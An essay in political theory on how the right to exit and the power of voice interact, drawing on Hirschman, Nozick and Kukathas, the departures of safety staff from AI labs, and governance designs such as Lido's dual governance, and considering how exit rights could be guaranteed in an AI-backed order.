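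Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes some of that attention to company leaders' own calls for a slowdown. Still, Coxon's departure resembles the exodus from East Germany in 1989 more than the quiet emigration of 1984, because everyone could see it and his colleagues could respond.

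Companies can also remove critics themselves. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied deliberate wrongdoing and said that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Only one side has given a detailed account, and fear among the remaining staff is difficult to observe from outside. But if the three are right, the firings also reduced voice among the staff who remained. A guaranteed right to leave would not have helped the fired researchers, because they wanted to stay.

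Some departures also take away people whose job was to find problems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Robinson's exit could produce a drain if his successors write less candid reports, leverage if the publicity leads OpenAI to take more care, or both.

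Dissent had not disappeared by late November. According to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, more than two dozen people told Axios that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Some researchers wanted to pause training. This suggests that not all the dissenters were gone, but it doesn't show how many people would have argued for a pause if nobody had left.

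Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI in 2020 is even harder to classify. He and several departing colleagues founded Anthropic the next year. OpenAI lost people who might have pushed it to be more careful, but its remaining researchers gained another place to work, which should have made their threats to leave more credible. Anthropic also became one more competitor in a race that Coxon now considers reckless.

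No published measurement appears to separate the effect of losing critics at these companies from the influence critics gain by being able to leave. A researcher would need to know how often staff raised objections before and after departures, how often managers acted on them, and who replaced the people who left. The researcher would also need to compare companies that lost many critics with similar ones that lost few. The public record mostly covers people who spoke out when they resigned, so it contains very little about those who left quietly or decided not to apply.

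The researchers' influence may not last anyway. Companies listen to them largely because they are hard to replace, and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, they will lose less when a researcher quits, and their staff may be among the first to find out whether employees keep their voice once AI can do their work.

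## If anyone may leave, does it matter whether those who stay can reform the order?

A community that loses its critics may become harder to reform, but this matters only if someone still needs it reformed. If the critics have found somewhere better and the people who stayed like their rules, perhaps nothing has gone wrong. Several political thinkers have defended similar views.

### The case for exit alone

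Suppose 60 of a town's 100 people want a strict religious life and 40 don't. If the 60 win a vote, the 40 live under rules they dislike. If the 40 persuade 11 others and win a vote to reform the rules, the remaining 49 are unhappy instead. But if the 40 move to a town of their own, all 100 get the rules they want.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Ralf Bader, also a philosopher, reconstructs the thought experiment behind it in *The framework for utopia*. In it, people can create worlds, inhabitants included, by imagining them. Everyone in a new world has the same power, so anybody who would prefer to live elsewhere can imagine another world and move there. Nobody may imagine inhabitants who are bound to love their world. Most worlds would presumably soon empty, but a few might be stable, meaning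 that nobody in them can think of another stable world they would rather join. Nozick thought that a stable world is the best possible one for the people in it.

In real life, communities take the place of worlds. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought people differ too much for any one community to be ideal for everyone. He therefore wanted a minimal state that would protect people from force and fraud and otherwise leave them to form, join and quit communities of every kind. Such a community could be a monarchy or a commune, and it wouldn't have to give its members a vote.

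The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defended a similar picture in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in the title's metaphor, a liberal society is the sea and its associations are the islands. Each association makes its own rules, and people who won't comply leave or face expulsion. The society is liberal because people can move between islands, even if many of the islands are illiberal. Kukathas cares above all about conscience, and he thinks a state violates conscience when it makes a religious community adopt an equality it doesn't believe in. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, criticize him for requiring only that communities tolerate one another and neither enslave people nor use force to stop them from leaving.

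The blogger Scott Alexander added a central authority in his 2014 essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. In the essay, a wizard gives groups of like-minded people islands to settle. A government called UniGov stops them from invading or polluting one another or broadcasting unwanted media across borders. Anyone who wants to leave an island can get a free ticket at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to stop them. Alexander also expects something like the leverage effect. Factory owners whose workers keep leaving for the communally owned factory down the road would have to let the rest unionize.

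On all these views, a community that has lost its dissenters has simply become one its members want.

### People who stay because leaving costs too much

Alexander himself doubts that many people would use such a right in the real world. Americans can easily drive to a state with different taxes, schools and gun laws and rent a room there, but few move for political reasons. He writes that people are "just rooted" by their property, friends, families and jobs.

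Kukathas replies that a choice is still free when it means giving up a great deal. He writes that "the magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom," in a passage that the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* quotes with approval. Other people may make leaving harder without doing anything wrong. An employer who raises a worker's pay gives him more to lose by quitting, but nobody would accuse her of trapping him. Kukathas also imagines Fatima, a village wife and mother who accepts her life and may not know that she could live differently, and he counts even her as free.

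Baccarini and Perhat answer with the example of Meliha, who hates her life in a similar village. In one version, she stays because she has never heard of anywhere else. In another, she knows about better places but would probably die on the journey, and her upbringing has taught her none of the skills she would need there. Nobody has forced her to stay, but unlike the worker with the raise, she has only miserable alternatives because of her community's own practices.

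A reader could accept Kukathas's definition of freedom and still reject the case for relying on exit alone, because that case also assumes that the people who stay like the rules. Bader points out that we can infer this in Nozick's thought experiment only because moving between worlds is almost effortless. When moving is hard, people may stay because their community isn't bad enough to justify leaving. A village could be perfectly stable even if everyone in it, like Meliha, stayed for that reason.

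UniGov would help Meliha by telling her about other islands and paying her fare. It could do much less for someone whose parents, customers and language are all in one place. Warren concludes that people need more voice the harder it is for them to leave, and this applies inside each community, however well exit is protected.

### Decisions that neighbors have to share

The anarchist writer Kevin Carson accepts that it is often easier to get around a bad rule than to change it. But in *Exit and Voice* he argues that workplaces, shared housing and small electricity grids each need a single policy, however freely people can move. If the people who use them don't decide together, the owner decides and everyone else must submit or leave. His targets include the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who proposed what he described as an "all 'exit,' no 'voice'" design, in which the world would be divided into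 thousands of tiny countries, each run by a corporation that ignores its residents' opinions.

Suppose the owner of a small power grid sets a rule for which homes lose power in a shortage. The rule costs each household $500 a year, and moving would cost $10,000. A household that would otherwise stay five more years would lose $2,500 under the rule, so it stays. The owner could make the rule up to four times as costly before moving became worthwhile. If the households could vote on the rule, they might fix it in an evening.

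A defender of exit would say that people should have checked the rules before moving in. Landlords and employers have to compete for newcomers, and anyone who values a vote can choose a cooperative. This reply works if people know the rules in advance and the owner can't change them later. It is less convincing once people have settled, because no contract covers every shortage and they now have something to lose by leaving. Carson's argument therefore supports giving people a say in what they have to share where they live and work, but it doesn't show that every club or religious order must be a democracy.

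### People who never chose

The founders of a community may all have agreed to its rules, but their grandchildren did not. Nozick saw this problem and thought somebody must make sure children learn about their alternatives. Alexander lets UniGov regulate how parents raise their children and makes every child attend a class about the other islands. Kukathas won't give a state that kind of authority over what is right. He admits that some groups in his archipelago could keep practicing female genital mutilation and that many children would be at the mercy of their groups.

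The philosopher Michael Otsuka takes a position between them. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) presents his argument that if people really could leave, respect for their choices would require accepting even hierarchical societies as legitimate. But he requires that people have equal opportunities for welfare, and that even a theocracy educate its children well enough to leave and do well elsewhere. Baccarini and Perhat doubt that this could last, because a theocracy that prepared its children so well might lose them. Its leaders would then have sincere religious reasons to stop, and somebody outside would need the authority to step in.

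Defenders of exit could reply that nobody chooses the country they are born in either. They could add that one vote among ten million gives a young woman in an oppressive village less control over her life than being able to leave. This seems right. Small children can't make much use of a vote or a right to leave, and they need protection from outside more than a voice in the community.

Technology could make the problem worse. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) applies Nozick's ideas to a world with advanced AI and imagines states that manufacture members whose values fit the state, so they never want to leave. Such members wouldn't complain either, so guaranteeing them both exit and voice would change nothing. Nozick's thought experiment excludes this case by forbidding anyone to imagine people who are bound to be content, but in a real order somebody would have to enforce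 the prohibition.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopes for a world with human-level AI or better, says it is unclear what leaving would mean for digital minds. For example, a mind running on its community's computers might be able to leave only if somebody moved it to another machine.

### Harms that follow people out

In his 1970 book, Hirschman pointed out that people cannot fully leave a public good or a public evil, meaning something that affects everyone whether or not they helped to produce it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people educated in public schools. An official who resigns over a disastrous war gives up his part in making the policy but still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman thought that people in this position had a good reason to stay and press for change.

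Leaving can even make the harm harder to stop. Suppose 48 of a town's 100 residents want to close a plant that pollutes the whole valley, three votes short of a majority. Ten of them move a few miles downwind, where they still breathe the smoke but can no longer vote on the plant. The town now has 90 residents, and the 38 opponents who stayed are eight votes short of a majority.

In Alexander's archipelago, UniGov would order the town to stop and use its army if necessary. Nozick's minimal state would also protect people whose neighbors had violated their rights. But somebody has to decide which effects count as harm and how much of each is acceptable. Earlier in his essay, Alexander complains that once a government may act against indirect harms, people argue endlessly over whether gay marriage or home schooling damages society. His plan moves many of these arguments off the islands, but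 UniGov would still face some of them in disputes between islands.

Separate islands would probably have fewer disputes with each other than people who share one set of rules, which counts in favor of the archipelago. When disputes do arise, the people affected need a say above the level of their own community, because they have no vote in the community that is harming them.

### Contented people can be wrong

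The philosopher William MacAskill has a different reason to want many communities. He proposes aiming for "viatopia" (2026), which *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes as a way station from which society could reach a very good future without yet deciding what that future is. Ramsahoye quotes one of his requirements, that "many different moral points of view can flourish." If nobody yet knows which view is right, losing any one of them could be a serious mistake that nobody would notice.

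Defenders of exit can welcome this goal. An archipelago protects unpopular views from majorities and lets people try many ways of living at once. When people move, others may learn which ways of living are going badly. But people on each island may hear only their own view. Ramsahoye describes a state of "perpetual pluralism", in which many cultures survive indefinitely but never use their differences to make moral progress. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the opposite danger, that some value systems might attract or outproduce the others until very little variety remained, even if everyone was always free to leave.

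The drain effect is therefore more serious for viatopia than for Nozick, because viatopia requires people to hear objections to their community as well as like it. Those objections can come from dissenters who stay or from people on other islands. Someone who values liberty for its own sake can reject this requirement and accept a community that never improves, as long as its members are free to leave.

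### Nobody can leave the guarantor

Most of these replies depend on a body that protects the right to leave. It must be strong enough to overrule any community, and people remain under it when they move between communities. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this body a "non-exitable enforcement layer." Bader makes a related point about Nozick's framework, in which people can choose their community but must live under the framework itself even if they would prefer a different one.

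Kukathas tries to avoid the problem by having no single authority over the archipelago. But if a community then stops its members from leaving, it isn't clear who may intervene. Baccarini and Perhat ask Otsuka a similar question, and it seems even harder for Kukathas to answer, because he wants communities to leave each other alone.

Followers of Nozick would reply that a guarantor that does very little will need little correction. He argued that a minimal state gives people who want power little reason to take it over, especially if its citizens stay alert. That defense relies on citizens having some voice, since their alertness is of little use if they can't act on what they see. The guarantor's few jobs are also difficult. UniGov promises to punish even the slightest coercion against someone who wants to leave, so its officials would have to decide, for example, whether a mother coerces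 her daughter by threatening never to speak to her again if she leaves. Officials will sometimes get such questions wrong, and a daughter they have failed has no other guarantor to turn to.

Alexander gives UniGov an army, taxes and a compulsory class for every child, and he expects the islanders to be proud of it, but he doesn't give them a way to overrule it.

The drain effect wouldn't remove UniGov's critics, because they have nowhere else to go. But they might still be weak. They would live on scattered islands with little in common, each island would decide how much outside information to let in, and UniGov's own representatives would teach children about the wider world. People who had found an island they loved might also take little interest in UniGov's politics, which is the substitution effect at a higher level.

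In an AI-backed order, the same software might decide exit cases on every island, so one mistake could trap people on all of them. If the software also preserved the founders' values, later generations might be unable to correct it.

A community can perhaps manage without internal reform if its adults can leave easily, someone outside protects its children, and it harms nobody else. The guarantor of exit must be open to reform, because people can't escape its power by leaving their community. People in every community, including those who have no vote at home, need some way to replace the guarantor's leaders and change its rules. A community's rulers might forbid their members to take part, so the guarantor would have to protect that vote as firmly as the right to leave.

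## How can exit be designed so that it supports voice?

The last chapter of Hirschman's 1970 book, "The Elusive Optimal Mix of Exit and Voice", offers no formula for that mix. He doubted that any balance between the two would stay right for long. Managers want freedom to act, so over time they learn to blunt whichever response troubles them. They may set up complaints procedures that let people vent, or get used to losing customers. Members change too. People who have always dealt with bad service by switching suppliers get no practice at arguing, and may never find out that it could have worked.

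Frey and Schneider quote Hirschman's warning about "the inborn tendencies toward instability of any optimal mix." He thought an organization that relies mainly on either exit or voice needs an occasional dose of the other. Problems also arise when members use one response and managers notice only the other. Users of the Nigerian railway left while its managers noticed only complaints, so the remedy there was more voice. Where members protest to managers who care only about losing them, the remedy is easier exit.

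In Franzini's model (*Efficient Institutions*, 2016), an organization can need both exit and voice because it can decline for several reasons. For example, a clinic might be failing because its manager is lazy, and losing patients could push him to work harder. Or he might not know what patients need, and somebody has to tell him. Franzini also found that people choose exit over more efficient voice only under particular conditions, so the problem is less general than Hirschman implied.

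Founders therefore can't set the right amount of exit once and for all, but they can choose the terms on which people leave. Seven kinds of terms have some precedent, though nobody appears to have tried them in an AI-backed order.

### A delay while grievances are heard

A country that wants to leave the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labor standards, must give two years' notice. The United States gave notice in November 1975, in a letter that listed its complaints, among them that the organization had become too political. It was paying a quarter of the budget, so the other members had reason to take the complaints seriously. They didn't satisfy the United States before the notice period ended, and it left in 1977. It returned in 1980 after deciding that the organization had improved.

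Governments can wait two years to leave, but even two weeks may be unsafe for a person whose rulers want to punish her. East Germans lost their jobs while officials considered their applications to leave. A notice period is safer if it delays the rulers' decision and lets the person leave at once.

Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a rule of this kind. People deposit ether with Lido, which uses it to help run Ethereum and passes most of the rewards on to them. The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* explains that only holders of a separate token, LDO, can propose and approve changes to the rules. They could vote to raise the fees, for instance. Depositors can withdraw, but Ethereum processes withdrawals through a single queue, so in a rush many would still be waiting when the change took effect.

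In 2025 LDO holders adopted a system described in Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*. Depositors who object to a decision can lock their tokens in escrow. Once the escrow holds 1 percent of all deposits, the decision is delayed by 5 to 45 days, depending on how many people join, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*. At 10 percent, no decision covered by the system can take effect until everyone in the escrow has withdrawn their ether. Before that point, the objectors can take their tokens back or the LDO holders can cancel the decision.

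The designers wanted depositors to be able to make a credible threat and then negotiate. But in Lido's *LDO+stETH dual governance (continuation)*, one of them admits that the people who notice a bad decision first will probably just leave, since leaving alone requires no coordination. He roughly guessed that up to 3 to 5 percent of deposits would leave this way, and the system is meant for depositors further back in the queue.

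He also rejected a suggestion to make objecting easier by letting depositors prove how much they owned without locking it up. Without the lockup, anyone who wanted to sabotage Lido could keep freezing its decisions. A state would face the same problem. A delay that any small group can trigger without sacrifice might stop a government from doing useful things, while one that demands a great sacrifice helps only the rich or desperate.

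Rulers can also move decisions outside the system that allows them to be delayed. Lido's system does not cover treasury spending, and some urgent decisions go through separate committees. There are good reasons for such exceptions, but if rulers could add more freely, few decisions would soon be subject to delay.

### Departures that force a review

The Swedish government chose to set up the commission on emigration that produced 21 volumes. A founding rule could instead require such an inquiry whenever departures pass a certain level. Frey and Schneider describe similar triggers online. If a Reddit community's moderators have been absent for long enough, Reddit treats the community as abandoned and other users can ask to take over. On Madrid's online platform, the city council had to consider any proposal that 1 percent of the population supported.

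A single threshold can miss the departures that matter most. Suppose an order of 100,000 people holds a review whenever 2 percent leave in a year. If 300 of its 1,000 nurses leave and almost nobody else does, only about 0.3 percent of the population has left, so there is no review even though the hospitals have lost 30 percent of their nurses. Separate thresholds for occupations, regions and age groups would catch this. They would also trigger more unnecessary reviews, but those do little harm.

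The inquiry must also have consequences. Madrid's rule obliged the council to consider a proposal but not to adopt it. If reviewers can put their recommendations to a binding vote, rulers have to take the inquiry seriously even if they are glad to see people go. The reviewers would also need to ask people why they left, because the totals don't show who left for a good job abroad and who left because they hated a law.

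Rulers can hide an exodus if they keep the only records. But the countries people move to can count arrivals, as West Germany did, and a rule could let reviewers use those figures.

### Returning, and voting from abroad

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights puts the right to leave one's country and the right to return to it in the same sentence. A right to return supports voice because critics can come back when reform looks possible and bring what they have learned. It also makes leaving less risky, so in Clark and colleagues' game it would have the same mixed effect on protest as guaranteed exit.

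Rulers can defeat the right by deciding who counts as a citizen. In February 2023, Nicaragua flew 222 political prisoners to the United States and stripped them of their nationality. A guarantee would have to forbid that, and someone outside the government would have to enforce it at the border.

Many countries let emigrants vote, and a few reserve parliamentary seats for them. French citizens abroad elect 11 of the 577 members of the National Assembly and have 12 senators. Italians abroad first elected their own members of parliament in 2006. Their votes gave the centre-left a majority of two in the Senate, and the centre-right government that had introduced the overseas seats lost office.

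If emigrants keep their votes, a leader can no longer make herself safer by driving out her opponents. If 51 of 100 voters support her and 20 opponents move abroad, she still has only 51 of 100 votes.

But emigrants don't have to live under the laws they vote for, and they don't always favor reform. In 1995 Croatia reserved 12 seats for citizens abroad, many of whom lived in neighboring Bosnia, and the ruling party won all 12. Reserved seats at least limit emigrants' power relative to residents. A country can also limit how long emigrants keep the vote. Until 2024, British citizens lost theirs after 15 years abroad, which is long enough for most people who left over a particular grievance to keep pressing it.

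### Leaving one function

People sometimes object to one thing their rulers do but are content with the rest. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the other members of what became the European Union let Denmark stay out of the common currency, defence cooperation and some other policies. Denmark kept its vote on nearly everything else. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, two thirds of Danish voters chose to join the defence cooperation.

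For thirty years, though, Denmark had no say in the defence decisions it had opted out of. Partial exit can also produce a lazy monopoly by drawing away the critics. Partial exit is therefore more likely to help voice if people who use another service keep their vote on the original one, and if the money follows them so that the original service's managers feel the loss.

Exit also works better for some services than for others. American food stamps let people choose among ordinary shops, which works well because shoppers buy groceries every week, can judge the quality and lose little by a bad choice. Parents choosing a school have none of these advantages, and nobody can opt out of national defence.

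Stanger would apply partial exit to AI. The history that an AI system builds up about a person makes the system useful to her, but she can't move that history to a rival company's system. Stanger wants people to be able to take it with them, as they keep a phone number when they change carriers. In an AI-backed order, a member might similarly dismiss an AI adviser or advocate without leaving the order.

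However, the new adviser must be independent. Stanger points out that a company still controls the AI agent it made, even on a user's own computer, if it wrote the agent's permissions and can change them. A person with a complaint against the government would gain little from choosing among five advisers that all take instructions from it.

### Leaving without being marked

Soviet officials, like those in East Germany, learned which citizens were discontented from their applications to emigrate. Many Soviet Jews who applied in the 1970s lost their jobs and were then refused permission to leave, so they had to go on living among officials who regarded them as disloyal and were less safe than if they had never applied.

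The simplest protection is to require no application. If some paperwork is unavoidable, a separate body could handle it and keep the names from the police and employers. Washington State has done something like this since 1991 by giving victims of domestic violence a substitute address, so they can move, receive mail and register to vote without revealing where they live.

Secrecy can also help people who never apply to leave. Gehlbach wonders what East Germany's leaders would have done if they could have treated more loyal citizens differently from less loyal ones. A small extension of his model suggests an answer. Suppose leaving is worth 0.5 to half the members and 0.3 to the other, more loyal half, nobody has organized, and the leaders get 0.2 for each member who leaves. Leaders who can tell the two halves apart will give each member just enough to stay, so the more loyal half get only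 0.3.

If the leaders can't tell the members apart, they have to offer everyone the same policy. An offer of 0.5 keeps everyone and leaves the leaders with 0.5 per member. An offer of 0.3 leaves them with 0.7 from each member who stays and 0.2 from each who goes, or 0.45 on average. The leaders therefore do better to offer 0.5, and the attached members gain because the leaders can't tell how attached they are.

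An AI system could undo this protection by using people's messages, purchases or travel to guess who wants to leave. Keeping exit files secret would then achieve little unless the order also limited what its systems could infer about people.

Secret exit also makes it hard to build public pressure. The East Germans who left quietly in 1984 gave those at home nothing to rally around, and a review can't begin if nobody counts departures. Publishing totals without names solves most of this, except in small groups. If a village has three doctors and the statistics show that one plans to leave, the police could easily find out which one. For small groups, the figures could include people only after they had left, but the warning would then come later.

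### Powers for those who stay

People who stay need a way to make rulers act, or the ease of leaving will be their only protection. Frey and Schneider suggest that online communities make their rules binding on administrators as well as members, and let members choose and remove administrators. Software might also pick juries of moderators at random. Members should be able to form lasting groups inside the community, as Wikipedia's editors do to fight vandalism or improve articles on a subject they know. Such groups could keep a campaign going after its leaders leave.

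Departures can push an opposition below the size it needs to use its powers. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry. After the 2013 election, the largest parties governed together, and the opposition had only 127 of 631 seats, about a fifth. The majority agreed to change the rules for that term so that 120 members would be enough. The German opposition was small because of an election and a coalition, not emigration, but an order that loses many critics could reach the same position with a majority less willing to change the rules. A founding rule could avoid the problem by lowering the threshold automatically when the opposition shrinks, or by letting people who have recently left still count toward the threshold.

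Official opposition can also become ineffective. Hirschman described how President Johnson's administration let officials who doubted the Vietnam War play the part of the official dissenter, which soothed their consciences and made their objections easy to predict and discount. An AI system whose job was to argue against every proposal could end up the same way. Officials might cite it as proof that they had considered the objections, and its resignation would not embarrass anyone.

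Leaders in Gehlbach's model may accept exit but always resist organizing, so founders who want both exit and voice should protect the right to organize at least as firmly as the right to leave. If they put the right to leave in the constitution but the right to organize in an ordinary law, rulers can more easily repeal the right to organize, which they also have more reason to oppose.

### What leavers take with them

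Moloch and Nouns let departing members take a share of the treasury. Clark and colleagues' game doesn't include such a payment, but adding one is simple. Suppose a citizen who leaves takes an amount *k* from the government. Leaving is then worth *E* + *k* to her, and the government keeps 1 − *k* instead of 1. As before, *c* is the cost of protest and *L* is what the government gains from keeping her. Protest brings reform when

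$$L > 1-k \quad \text{and} \quad 0 < E+k \le 1-c$$

Suppose *c* is 0.2, *E* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.8. If the government gives way, it gets 0.8 and so does she.

| Share taken (k) | Leaving is worth to her | Government gets if she leaves | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | The government would ignore a protest, so she leaves |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | She protests and the government gives way |
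| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | She leaves at once |

Without a share, the government would rather lose her than return the benefit. A share of 0.3 makes losing her worse for the government than reform, while leaving her willing to wait for reform. At 0.8 the government would be willing to reform, but she leaves before it can. With these numbers, reform requires a share of more than 0.2 and no more than 0.7.

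That range narrows as protest becomes harder. If the government raises *c* to 0.7 by threatening protesters with prison, no share brings reform, because any payment large enough to make the government give way also makes leaving better than protesting. Paying leavers therefore supports voice only if the order also protects protesters.

No single share suits everyone either. A woman with poor prospects elsewhere, whose *E* is −0.4, needs more than 0.4 before her threat to leave is credible. A man whose *E* is 0.5 will leave without protesting if he gets more than 0.3. Paying more to people with worse prospects would give both a reason to stay and protest, but officials would have to judge those prospects, and people would have a reason to understate them.

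The model also treats the money as the government's own. In practice, the people who stay may have to make up the loss. The Nouns split also showed that a payout can attract people who join only to collect it. A waiting period before new members qualify would discourage that.

Leavers and rulers may also disagree about who owes whom. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for their schooling, but it stopped collecting the tax the next year under American pressure. The tax was meant to keep people in, but a state that has just paid for somebody's medical training does have some claim. Founders would do better to settle the formula for what each side owes before anyone knows who will want to leave.

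### If rulers barely need their members

A government that drew its income from AI might have a very low *L*. In the worked example, no share, however large, brings reform if *L* is at or below 0.3, the sum of *c* and *E*. If *L* is 0.2, the government gives way only when *k* is above 0.8, and at that level she would already have left. She still benefits, because she takes money she would otherwise have lost, but the people who stay gain nothing.

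| Design | Effect when rulers barely need members | What the enforcer must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before decisions | Buys time to leave; rulers can wait it out | The freeze on decisions |
| Review after departures | Weak, unless it leads to a binding vote | An honest count and the vote |
| Return and votes abroad | Strong if elections can remove rulers | Entry at the border and the count of votes |
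| Leaving one function | Helps those who switch; little pressure on rulers | Transfer of money and records |
| Confidential exit | Still protects leavers | Secrecy of files and limits on surveillance |
| Protected opposition | Strong if its powers are binding | The powers themselves |
| Share of resources | Still compensates leavers; brings no reform | The payment |

In this case, only designs that give people the right to remove or overrule rulers still produce reform, because they work even when rulers don't fear departures. But these rights need an enforcer. If the rulers can reprogram the systems that count votes, release money and open the border, they can take these rights away whenever they want.

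Some designs require less trust because outsiders can carry out part of them. Other countries can count arrivals and shelter people whose names must stay secret, and a bank abroad can hold the leavers' share in advance. A vote that removes a government has to take effect inside the country, so it is the hardest to protect from outside.

### Who can switch it off?

Nobody can change Lido's escrow contract, even to fix a mistake, so Lido also has an emergency committee with seven members. Any four can stop decisions from going through automatically, and any five can disable the whole system and return full control to the LDO holders. Three of the seven list roles at Lido and four come from outside security organizations, so disabling the system takes at least one Lido insider and two outsiders.

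These emergency powers were due to expire in June 2026. Before then, a proposal described on Lido's forum called for extending them by a year, partly because AI tools were helping people find software weaknesses much faster. None of the weaknesses found in Lido's own code had cost anyone money. The argument for an extension is reasonable, but it could apply equally well next year, and if the powers are renewed every year, they will be hard to distinguish from permanent ones.

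Stanger suggests making such a guardian easier to watch. The operators of an AI system could prove which software it is running without being able to read what people do with it, as Apple already does for some of its cloud services. Members could then find out if somebody had altered the program that processes exits, but they would still need a court, a foreign government or a large enough crowd to make the operators change it back.

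Stanger also argues that a company that creates its own overseer decides what the overseer may examine and for how long. The same reasoning suggests that neither the rulers nor their software supplier should choose who holds the emergency keys to an exit guarantee. Members could elect some keyholders, former members could elect others, and independent foreign courts could appoint the rest. The keys could expire unless all three groups renewed them, while the right to leave would continue without a vote.
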